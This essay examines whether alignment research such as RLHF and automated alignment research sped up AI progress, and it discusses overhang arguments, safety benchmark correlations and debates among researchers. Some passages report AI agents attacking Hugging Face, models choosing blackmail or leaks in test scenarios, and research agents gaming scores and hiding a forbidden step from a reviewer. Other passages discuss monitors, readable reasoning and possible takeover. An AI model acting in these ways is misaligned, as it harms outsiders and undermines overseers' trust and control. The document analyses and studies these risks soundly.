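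This estimate assumes the absence of every safety-minded team, so the share due to RLHF alone is smaller. Without RLHF, OpenAI could still have released a chatbot trained with supervised learning, and it might have done nearly as well. The estimate also assumes that the large models of 2022 would still have existed. If the scale-up from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had also come later, D would be longer, and the critic's figure of two years would be easier to believe.

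The months in the table are delays to the chatbot boom, while Christiano and Habryka were estimating the delay to AGI. A boom that started a year late would delay AGI by a full year only if progress afterwards went at the same pace. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks makes sense only if investors and researchers, starting later with better chips, would have made up most of the lost time.

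## Whether faster progress early means slower progress later

If the chatbot boom had started later and companies had made up most of the lost time, they would have advanced faster than they actually did. Many alignment researchers used to fear that holding AI back would leave unused potential, called an overhang, which somebody would eventually exploit all at once. It seemed better to use up that potential early, while models were too weak to do much harm, so that progress would be slower once models became dangerous.

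In *What just happened?*, Ngo traces the idea to at least a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. It was then a background consideration about how suddenly AI might arrive. Later, people began to use it as a reason to make rapid progress themselves.

### What the argument claims

Nobody disputes that speeding up AI today makes it reach every level of ability sooner. But the world will also have fewer chips when AI reaches each level, so AI should improve more slowly from there. A reader who defended this argument against Ngo cared most about the months when models are close to dangerous, because alignment research and politics both get much easier when people can see what they are dealing with. Someone who agrees might accept losing a year now to make that period longer.

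The unused potential can take several forms:

- In a hardware overhang, the chips already exist, and better software could suddenly get far more out of them.
- In a software overhang, existing models could do more than anyone has managed to get them to do, perhaps for want of a better prompt or training method.
- In an investment overhang, companies spend much less on AI than they would if they understood what it could do.

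In defending RLHF, Christiano argued that without it people would underestimate AI for longer and then speed up abruptly when they noticed their mistake. He also thought it much better for training a transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion would find it harder to multiply its spending again.

Later in 2023, he applied the same reasoning to agents, which are programs that let a language model carry out a task over many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on the models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a small extra investment in agents could produce a big jump in what AI could do. He compared such neglected opportunities to "dry tinder".

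### How much time comes back

Christiano guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress enough to give back half a day. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from zero to 0.9. If each day lost now returns *r* days later, and a later day is worth *v* of today's, then acceleration helps only if

r × v > 1.

If losing a day now gains half a day later, as Christiano estimated, speeding up AI is a net benefit only if a later day is worth more than two of today's. If it gains only a fifth of a day, a later day has to be worth more than five. Christiano thought a day with very powerful systems was probably worth about twice as much for technical research, and in many cases much more, because researchers could study dangerous behaviour directly. He expected the difference to be larger for policy, since governments react mainly to what AI can already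 do. These estimates left him ambivalent about speeding up agents.

He didn't think the argument applied to every kind of progress. If everything speeds up by a day, AI arrives a day sooner and no later slowdown makes up for it, so the average value of *r* across all inputs must be zero. Neglected inputs have an above-average *r* because spending on them can still grow quickly. He guessed that *r* was above zero for software and well below zero for making more or better chips.

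He also believed the world would probably have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, because later progress would have been slower and safety researchers would have had something useful to study. But he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time GPT-3 appeared. By his own reckoning, the argument is a better defence of his early work on RLHF than of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than two years after GPT-3.

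Critics replied in 2023 that AI progress is exponential, so a small push early on has large effects later. This is wrong if the growth rate stays the same, because a push that moves progress forward by a year then brings every later milestone forward by exactly a year. The effect is larger only if the push also raises the growth rate, for instance by attracting money.

### A worked example

Suppose that the hardware available for AI grows fourfold each year and that software becomes three times as efficient, so that their product grows twelvefold. Suppose also that danger begins when the product reaches 1,000,000 times today's level. That takes

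log(1,000,000) / log(12) = 5.6 years,

by which time there is about 2,200 times as much hardware as today. These figures are only illustrative.

Now suppose that somebody makes a one-off discovery that improves software twelvefold. Danger begins a year sooner, after 4.6 years, with a quarter of the hardware. To see what this does to the final stage, in which AI goes from dangerous to far beyond human ability, suppose it would have taken 12 months with the original hardware and that its length varies with the inverse square root of the hardware:

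length = 12 months × √(original hardware / actual hardware).

With a quarter of the hardware, the final stage doubles to 24 months. It starts a year earlier and lasts a year longer, so it ends on the same date as before. Because of the discovery, researchers spend an extra year working with the systems that matter instead of waiting for them, which is about the best result the argument's defenders could hope for.

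It is also too generous, because companies would add more hardware during the final stage. If hardware keeps growing fourfold a year, and the original final stage still takes 12 months, the new one takes 19 months. That recovers 7 of the 12 months lost, which happens to be close to Christiano's guess of half.

The discovery might also impress investors. If their money raises hardware growth to tenfold a year, danger begins after only 3.3 years, with about as much hardware as in the original scenario.

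| Case | Danger begins after | Hardware by then, compared with today | Final stage if hardware stops growing | Final stage if hardware keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discovery | 5.6 years | 2,200 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| Discovery, hardware still grows 4x a year | 4.6 years | 560 times | 24 months | 19 months |
| Discovery, hardware grows 6x a year | 3.9 years | 1,100 times | 17 months | 14 months |
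| Discovery, hardware grows 10x a year | 3.3 years | 2,100 times | 12 months | 10 months |

In the last case, the world loses more than two years of preparation, and the final stage does not get any longer. If hardware keeps growing at the new rate, the final stage is two months shorter.

The square root is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If chips made no difference to the final stage, it would last 12 months in every case, and the early discovery would simply bring the danger forward by a year. The type of improvement matters too. A one-off twelvefold increase in hardware would also bring the danger forward by a year, but the final stage would have three times the original hardware and so last about 7 months.

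### Investment and chips after ChatGPT

Investment in AI rose enormously. Ngo cites figures showing that it accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies' capital spending now exceeds global investment in oil and natural gas production. ChatGPT didn't cause all of this, but its launch drew many billions of dollars into the field and set off a race between large companies, so it is hard to treat the chatbot as a software improvement that did not affect hardware growth. The reader who defended the argument acknowledged that impressive demonstrations could undermine it by attracting investment in hardware, but had not worked through the details.

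Another reader answered that manufacturers were already making as many chips as current technology allows, however much investors might offer. Christiano had expected such limits, writing in 2023 that if AI companies bought every available chip, they would get one quick boost from training bigger models. The next boost would have to wait until TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, produced more, and the one after that would require new factories. If he was right, hardware growth should stay well below the worst case in the table.

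But limits on chip supply also weaken the original worry. If new factories take years to build, a boom that started later would have had to wait for them too, so the sudden burst of spending that Christiano feared couldn't have produced a sudden burst of hardware. Defenders who argue that slow factory construction limits today's boom have to accept that it would also have limited the boom caused by a delay.

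Chips get cheaper even if nobody is racing to build AI, so a delay would have made some extra hardware available later. One reader of *What just happened?* once found the overhang argument "extremely convincing" but now thinks recent events are reasonable evidence against it. The reader thinks that if the rush into language models had started four years later, four more years of falling chip prices wouldn't have made it much faster.

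The worked example gives a rough size for this effect. If the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years, a four-year delay lets it buy four times as much. Under the square-root assumption, this halves the final stage, say from 24 months to 12. The delay would then add four years early and remove one year near the end, so avoiding it was worthwhile only if a late year is worth more than four early ones. That is possible, but it is a much harder condition to meet than Christiano's factor of two.

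Some readers expected a bigger penalty for starting late. One argued that companies would have expanded the chip supply whenever the race began, and would have done it faster in a later race. Hardly anyone would have worked on alignment before then, and the researchers who joined once the race began would have had less time. This is the best case for having started early, because it doesn't require unused chips to pile up. But it does require the later expansion to be steeper, and the reader, who wanted somebody to make the argument quantitative, gave no figures. Richer companies and better machinery might have made the expansion steeper, but chipmakers would have started from a smaller base, without the factories that the real boom paid for.

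Investors are also trying to remove the limits on chip supply. Ngo's example is Situational Awareness, an investment fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety research at OpenAI. Ngo says the fund has just invested $400 million to break a bottleneck in chip production, and presents this as AI safety people choosing the investments that speed up AI progress most. Leo Gao objected that he doesn't think of the people at the fund as AI safety people, but another reader pointed out that its research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at MIRI. Either way, people who know the overhang argument well are helping to increase the supply of chips.

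### Software-only acceleration

In a software-only singularity, also called software-only acceleration, AI keeps improving its own software, faster and faster, without a growing supply of chips. Ngo names Tom Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt, who both study how AI might automate its own development, among those who take this possibility seriously. He says Christiano does too, in talks and writing that are not public.

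Ngo doesn't expect AI progress to run away through software improvements alone, but he thinks people who do expect it can no longer use the overhang argument. They had counted on a shortage of chips to slow AI down near the end, and software-only acceleration wouldn't need more chips. If it happened, anyone who had advanced software to use up the spare hardware would have brought it closer.

The defender replied that Ngo was confusing earlier with faster. Even a software-only process has to run on chips. With fewer of them, companies can run fewer AI researchers and test fewer ideas, so the process takes longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, is fairly confident that software-only acceleration will happen. He has suggested, somewhat whimsically, culling the world's AI chips to slow it down, which would be pointless if hardware didn't matter.

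The defender is right about this, and Ngo's claim that the two beliefs are incoherent is too strong. Software-only acceleration doesn't need the supply of chips to grow, but its speed can still depend on how many chips there are. How much it depends on them is an open question, and in the worked example the answer determines whether the early discovery gains an extra year or no time at all.

Another reply accepted the defender's logic but objected to the timing. Its writer thought it somewhat more likely than not that AI's improvements to its own software would dominate progress before the world had used up the hardware overhang. They expected this to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware investment, probably in the next two or three years. If so, the attempts to use up the overhang were "approximately pessimally timed", though the writer stressed that this was uncertain.

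This is a more damaging objection than Ngo's. Using up an investment overhang early helps if spending has levelled off by the time AI becomes dangerous, because nobody can then multiply it again, but it does harm if companies are still building data centres as fast as they can. Amodei has written that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, and the growth in hardware investment has not levelled off. If dangerous systems are still 15 years away, the early spending may still prove to have helped, but the people most worried about the next few years have the least reason to expect that.

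### An argument that can excuse almost anything

Ngo also objects to how people chose what to speed up. In his account, they picked an input to AI progress that they wanted to defend and assumed, often without saying so, that something else would hold AI back later. Different people did this for algorithms, investment, public understanding, and getting more out of existing models. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the assumed bottleneck is always something that nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on.

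He also gives examples from outside research. Some AI safety advocates in Washington have worked on making it easier for foreign AI researchers to get American visas. He has talked to several people in AI governance who are considering starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. These people may have had good reasons, but their efforts would remove two more constraints that other people's arguments might rely on.

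Christiano's accounting supports Ngo's point. If the average time returned across all inputs is zero, a community that finds reasons to speed up every input gets no time back. But Christiano ranked the inputs, said which ones he thought gave no time back, and strongly discouraged people from deliberately improving agents as a way to make AI safer, so he did not fully make the mistake Ngo describes.

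His position still has a weak point. He wanted training runs to be expensive by the time AI became transformative, but much of the money for a $10 billion training run goes to chips. That spending gives chipmakers a reason to expand, and he considered a larger supply of chips one of the worst things to bring forward. In theory, spending could rise without increasing the supply if companies only competed for existing chips, but after ChatGPT they also paid for new ones.

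Ngo asked for a written version of the argument to respond to, because different people seemed to defend different versions at different times. The defender didn't know of a great one but suggested Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Christiano's posts. They also corrected Ngo for treating hardware as a fallback for when other arguments failed. Bostrom had treated it as the main concern from the beginning and thought a software overhang was possible but perhaps less likely. So the defenders hadn't changed their argument, but it is still surprising that nobody wrote a more careful version of it, given that it supported speeding up a technology the defenders feared.

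### Altman's use of the argument

Ngo remembers Altman arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would help reduce a possible hardware overhang. Altman made the same argument in a blog post. The argument was respectable, and it corresponds to the second case in the table, in which better software arrives early, when there are fewer chips to run it on.

Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories. Anyone who wanted chips to be scarce when AI became dangerous should have opposed this. Ngo was shocked and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman could have changed his mind, or wanted the chips to serve OpenAI's customers, but the same chips could also run automated researchers.

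Altman's plans show why the overhang argument was a poor basis for trusting a company, though the argument could be correct even if he never believed it. Any slowdown from OpenAI's early progress in software depended on OpenAI and its rivals not rushing to build more hardware afterwards, and they had strong commercial reasons to rush.

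## Whether safety gained as much as capabilities did

Under the plan of differential progress, speeding up AI could still have been worthwhile if the same work advanced alignment even more. Nobody can measure that in months, but developers do score their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and researchers designed many of these to measure safety. If alignment researchers made models safer as well as more useful, safety scores should have risen. But a model's safety score can also rise just because the model has become more capable.

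### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how often ordinary gains in capabilities are presented as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

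capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight, which is larger when the benchmark separates the models well. This single score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56. A separate analysis of 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text, gave broadly similar results.

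For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones give −100%. For comparison, two capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

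| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI on hard questions | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Supervising AI on hard questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Freedom from social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
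| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's rules.

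About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The two that measure human preferences are the most relevant to judging RLHF's record. One of them, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the same kind of human comparison that RLHF uses in training. A company could raise its ranking there by training a bigger model, without addressing the dangers that worried alignment researchers. Ren and colleagues also complained that work by safety teams or famous safety researchers is labeled safety research by default. Ngo made a similar charge two years later.

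Ren and colleagues were too quick to dismiss scalable oversight. QuALITY and GPQA supply difficult questions for experiments in which people try to get correct answers with an AI's help. Such an experiment can compare ways of supervising the same model, so it matters little that a stronger model would answer more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues make the same allowance for one measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They accept that the measure may work for comparing techniques on a single model, but find it misleading across models, where its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%. They reply that researchers rarely stick to such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

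### What the correlations leave out

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the study, objected that more capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have given them more safety training. The correlation might then reflect the industry's history more than anything about the benchmark. Choosing different models could also raise or lower it. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show cause and effect and may not hold for later models, and suggested comparing models trained in similar ways. He still considered the correlations a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models grow.

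The study is also of limited use in the argument about RLHF, because a rank correlation doesn't measure the overall level of safety. If every developer adopted a method that made its models refuse dangerous requests twice as often, all the models would be safer, but their ranking might not change. The study therefore doesn't measure how much alignment research achieved, though it does show that rising scores on many popular benchmarks are poor evidence of achievement.

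A safety property that improves with capability can still be a real gain. A model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in some uses, even if nobody worked on its safety. But total risk can rise at the same time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) says, for example, that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't.

Later researchers have confirmed part of the result. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, and more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Refusing harmful requests seemed to be a separate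 property, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Safety may not be a single thing that can keep up with capabilities or fall behind. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that eight safety benchmarks, given to 134 models, measured three separate abilities. One overall safety factor explained only 47% of the variation, compared with 71% for Ren and colleagues' single capabilities score.

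Studies of what models do, as opposed to what they know, mostly find that capability brings little safety with it:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their reluctance to take dangerous actions.
- In an experiment on planning for robots, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), safety improved about 45% as fast as the ability to make workable plans across 18 open models. Most of that gain came from larger models making more plans that worked at all. Their awareness of danger improved only about a sixth as fast as their planning.
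- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a narrow test about human rights, finds that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to be cautious about all such figures. It compared models' knowledge with their tendency to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models, which would suggest that more knowledgeable models behave worse. Across 40 models it shrank to −0.16, though the uncertainty was large enough that the original figure might still be right. Two safety benchmarks also appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the relationship vanished across 18.

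Researchers can measure some safety properties separately from capabilities, and these have not improved automatically. That supports the old argument that alignment needed people to work on it. But it doesn't show whether their work made up for the speed-up, which is what Ngo and Anthropic's Sam Marks argued about in August 2026.

### How much worse today's systems could have been

Marks agreed that alignment work had made AI more commercially valuable. In his comments on *What just happened?*, he called this basically inevitable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment. He expected progress on deeper problems to improve the products too. Evidence that alignment research sped up capabilities was therefore "far from decisive" for him. To show that the work might also have done good, he named three ways in which today's systems could be worse:

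1. They could cause far more havoc. Marks thinks that current AIs are capable of a great deal of damage and mostly refrain from it, with some help from safeguards.
2. They could have no readable reasoning. Current models write out something like their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor.
3. They could be nearly useless on tasks without checkable answers. An AI might be superb at increasing a bank balance and no help in investigating how other AIs behave.

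Ngo agreed that many things had gone much better than expected. But he thought most of these were ways "we 'got lucky'", not things alignment researchers had done well, so he was wary of taking them as proof of a good strategy. Marks accepted that there had been plenty of luck and that it was important to separate it from useful work.

The first point is less reassuring after the events of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude models hacked outsiders. Marks had allowed for this, saying that AIs sometimes cause a medium amount of havoc under certain conditions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes several studies in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Adding safety instructions to the prompt typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10%.

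Luck can't easily explain the differences between developers, however, because any good fortune in how language models turned out benefited them all equally. In Wang and colleagues' scenarios, the model Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. After adjusting for capability, they found that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. The study covers only a few models from each company and doesn't identify the cause, but it fits Marks's view that developers' safety work matters. It offers less evidence on whether alignment researchers had to start when they did.

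Ngo's explanation works better for readable reasoning. Language models can reason in words because they learned from human writing, and nobody had to invent that as a safety measure. Their reasoning also seems to have stayed at least partly readable into 2026. In August of that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tended to appear in its reasoning, but warned that this might not be true of future models. The evidence is limited even for Opus 4.8, because investigators are least likely to find misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the text.

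Marks thinks all three advantages come largely from building AI out of language models. Irving had helped turn DeepMind towards language models, so alignment researchers could claim some credit. But they can't claim that credit and also say somebody else would have built the same models just as soon.

Marks compared his position to that of engineers who improve the aim of weapons to reduce civilian deaths, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to people who try to prevent a great war but end up building weapons so precise that governments spend hundreds of billions on them. In an invented example, if the engineers halve the civilian deaths from each strike and the generals order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. A benchmark score is like the number of deaths per strike. Whether alignment research made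 the world safer also depends on how many models companies deploy, how powerful they are and how soon they arrive.

### Problems that companies would have fixed anyway

Safety gained even less from the speed-up if companies would have fixed the same problems anyway. A commenter called Raemon put this argument to Marks, using Wei Dai's distinction between "legible" safety problems, which are easy to see and understand, and illegible ones. Companies have their own reasons to solve the legible problems. Sooner or later an incident like the attack on Hugging Face gets the attention of chief executives and politicians and gives researchers real misbehaviour to study. Raemon thought that if safety-minded people had never helped the companies move faster, such an incident would have come later, but researchers would have had about as long afterwards to use what they learned. They would also have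 had more years beforehand to work on problems that no company would pay them to solve. Even if most of that work had failed, a list of dead ends would have been useful.

Raemon therefore presumed that commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless", unless someone has a specific argument otherwise. He said such an argument might be based on overhangs, company culture or the state of AI governance.

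Another commenter answered that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix it but not obvious enough for the world to pause until the fix is ready. Suppose a problem becomes obvious three years before AI becomes dangerous and takes four years to solve. If work starts only when the problem is obvious, the solution comes a year late, unless everyone pauses for a year. A year of early work would have closed the gap. But if that early work also makes models more profitable and brings the whole timeline forward by a year, anyone working on the illegible problems has one less year to solve them.

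The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack supports this answer. Companies increased their safety work, and Anthropic postponed one model by at least six weeks, but they carried on without first solving the underlying problem. Raemon's argument requires enough time after a warning, though not a permanent halt.

The commenter who made the distinction accepted a weaker version of Raemon's argument, that the more visible a problem is, the more likely it is to get enough attention eventually, so one more researcher makes less difference. Making problems visible, or improving people's ability to tell how large the risks are, would be more valuable. The commenter thought that most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do more good if they left to work for an outside or government evaluator.

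Ren and colleagues had given similar advice for different reasons. They wanted safety researchers to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable, and to leave those that will go away. The two tests can give different results, because a problem can be commercially visible and still get worse with scale. Sycophancy passes both, since it increased with capability in their study and flattered customers have little reason to complain.

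Another reader objected to comparing today's models with unaligned ones that companies deploy just as quickly. The reader argued that a company that sold too destructive a model would face lawsuits, arrests or regulation, and would then have less money to develop the next one. On this view, alignment is one of the main bottlenecks on capabilities, and anyone who removes that bottleneck lets the whole field move faster.

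Marks had already said that this effect is easy to exaggerate. Very smart models are valuable even if they aren't well aligned, and he thinks companies still compete mainly on intelligence. He also observed that when alignment work improves a product, a company can assign it to people who don't care much about safety. That weakens the case for safety-minded researchers doing such work, although Marks thinks many of them should gain experience with commercial systems so they can quickly put other safety measures into practice.

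### Automated alignment research

Much of this work now depends on a plan to have each generation of AI help make the next one safe, and Marks wanted Ngo to address it. The plan works only if, at every step, the current AI does not take over and is useful for aligning its successor without sabotaging the work. Marks argued that if the plan has any chance, making each generation slightly better at alignment research, or slightly less likely to sabotage it, is worth a lot.

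Ngo replied that developers have no reliable way to tell how close an AI is to taking over, so they can go on believing the plan works until it fails. He compared them to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only as long as the people he ruled remained divided. But copies of the same model might cooperate easily.

Anthropic has started to test the useful half of the plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems, ten in all, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in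 how a task is scored).

For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score on three to five safety benchmarks. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

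share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40% rather than 50%.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

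Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems that had any, taking about six hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, against an average of 20% for six human proposals, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and conclude that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine.

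The agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This comparison makes the automated method look better than it is, because Anthropic's usual training also has to deal with everything outside the ten problems.

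The agents mostly improved on known ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some imitated the benchmark in their training data, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The monitor was itself Opus 4.8, so it may share blind spots with the agents.

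Anthropic hosts a version of the paper under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its abstract says the agents preserved general capability, while the other version says they "largely" preserved it. The other version's narrower title describes the paper better, because the agents worked on failures that people had already defined and built tests for.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating the remaining alignment research could fail even if the AI doesn't sabotage it. Many alignment tasks are too vague to score and too difficult for people to supervise well. Automated research on them could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident that a dangerous system is safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and chose problems with existing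 benchmarks partly to avoid it. Their encouraging results therefore apply to the part of alignment research where mistakes are easiest to catch.

The concern about speed follows from the same strengths. If poor alignment delays a product, an agent that fixes it in 60 hours helps the company sell the product and start on the next one sooner. An agent that searches the literature, trains a model and tries again until its score improves could also do this with a mathematics benchmark, and Anthropic has published the software. Marks acknowledges that AI speeds up tasks with checkable answers much more than the less checkable work that safety often needs. The experiment rejected methods that clearly made a model less capable, but it did not limit how much more capable a method could make one.

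Anthropic answers that AI is already beginning to build itself, and that safety research has to be automated to keep pace. If companies will automate capabilities research anyway, refusing to automate alignment research would leave it further behind. This is the old argument that capabilities will advance regardless, but it is now easier to test. Researchers could give the same agents 48 hours on capability benchmarks and 48 hours on safety benchmarks, then compare how much the scores improve. They would still need a way to score progress on alignment problems that have no benchmark.

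## Charges of bad faith and the break between former colleagues

Ngo expects automated alignment research to speed up AI much more than its supporters predict. He can easily imagine that it would have led companies to invent reasoning models if they had started on it a few years earlier. In *What just happened?*, he treats the arguments for this research as the latest in a long series that alignment researchers accepted because they already wanted to do the work.

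He calls the habit "pragmatic alignment". People justified their projects by predicting good consequences, and almost nobody objected in public when someone misused such a prediction. Predictions about AI are vague enough to justify nearly any job, and the jobs that felt important also tended to bring money, prestige and contact with powerful people. Because colleagues were reluctant to question one another's motives, nobody established who believed their own arguments, who had fooled themselves and who was lying.

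Ngo accuses Altman of lying. To describe most of the others, he adapts the researcher Ajeya Cotra's distinction between saints, sycophants and schemers. In his version, a sycophant flinches from criticising powerful people or even from thinking badly of them. An honest person can do this without planning to deceive anyone. Ngo thinks that when enough people behave this way, the result is pessimization, in which they push the world away from their stated goal, though not necessarily to the worst possible outcome.

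### The evidence of motivated reasoning

Ngo's evidence is circumstantial. He says people at Anthropic justify their work by talking sometimes about alignment, sometimes about beating OpenAI or China, and increasingly about beating Republicans. That doesn't show much, since a company can have several aims and different employees may hold different ones.

Ngo makes a better case when he argues that each justification depended on another. In his account, which he admits is stylised, MIRI and the early Christiano worked directly on the hard parts of alignment. Christiano then went to OpenAI to do work that was meant to make more of that research possible, and Amodei scaled up models partly to help projects like Christiano's. Each step away from the original problem adds a chance that the benefit never arrives. If each of the two steps had an even chance of succeeding, scaling would have had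 a one-in-four chance of producing any research on the hard problems, while it improved capabilities immediately. Yet people came to see Amodei as a central example of someone who cares about alignment, and Ngo thinks this helped Amodei build Anthropic.

Ngo also looks for cases where people ignored evidence. Christiano, for example, helped write the InstructGPT study but left it out of his 2023 assessment of what RLHF had done. Ngo says that if Christiano distrusted the result, he should have explained why. That is a fair criticism of the assessment, but the omission is weak evidence of bad faith, because Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments and the study's best-known result was less damaging to his claim than Ngo thought.

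Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years at the company, only an endorsement of its safety team. One of Christiano's tests for integrity is to imagine that choosing an option would tell everyone you are the kind of person who chooses it. Ngo thinks this test misses the most harmful case, in which you never criticise your employer and people who don't know this about you trust the company as a result. He also complains that hardly any of the field's influential figures have published an account of their mistakes, and lists Yudkowsky, Shulman and Karnofsky among those who haven't.

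He includes himself in much of this. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing the post, he found that he had once strongly downvoted an early post by the researcher Adam Shimi about the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies. He thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he is "viscerally horrified" by how sycophantic he was. He doesn't want much credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because his team dissolved. He accepts that readers should be more sceptical of him because he preaches integrity with the money and reputation he got from working there.

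These admissions make Ngo a more believable witness to what it feels like to work at such a company. They are weaker evidence about anybody else, and a person who regrets his own motives may be too quick to see them in former colleagues. Leo Gao agreed that the post correctly describes many of the dynamics, but said it didn't describe his own reasoning. Another reader pointed out that Ngo's contrarian writing has earned him a lot of respect, so he may be following incentives too.

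### Whether the costs have to be counted

A commenter called Lukas suggested two ways Ngo could prove that people were rationalising. Ngo could show that any clear-eyed weighing of benefits and downsides would have gone against the work, but then he would have to say how large the downsides were. Or he could show that the arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that wishful thinking explains them better than an honest attempt to get the answer right. Lukas wasn't persuaded that Christiano's defence of RLHF was bad enough to support that conclusion.

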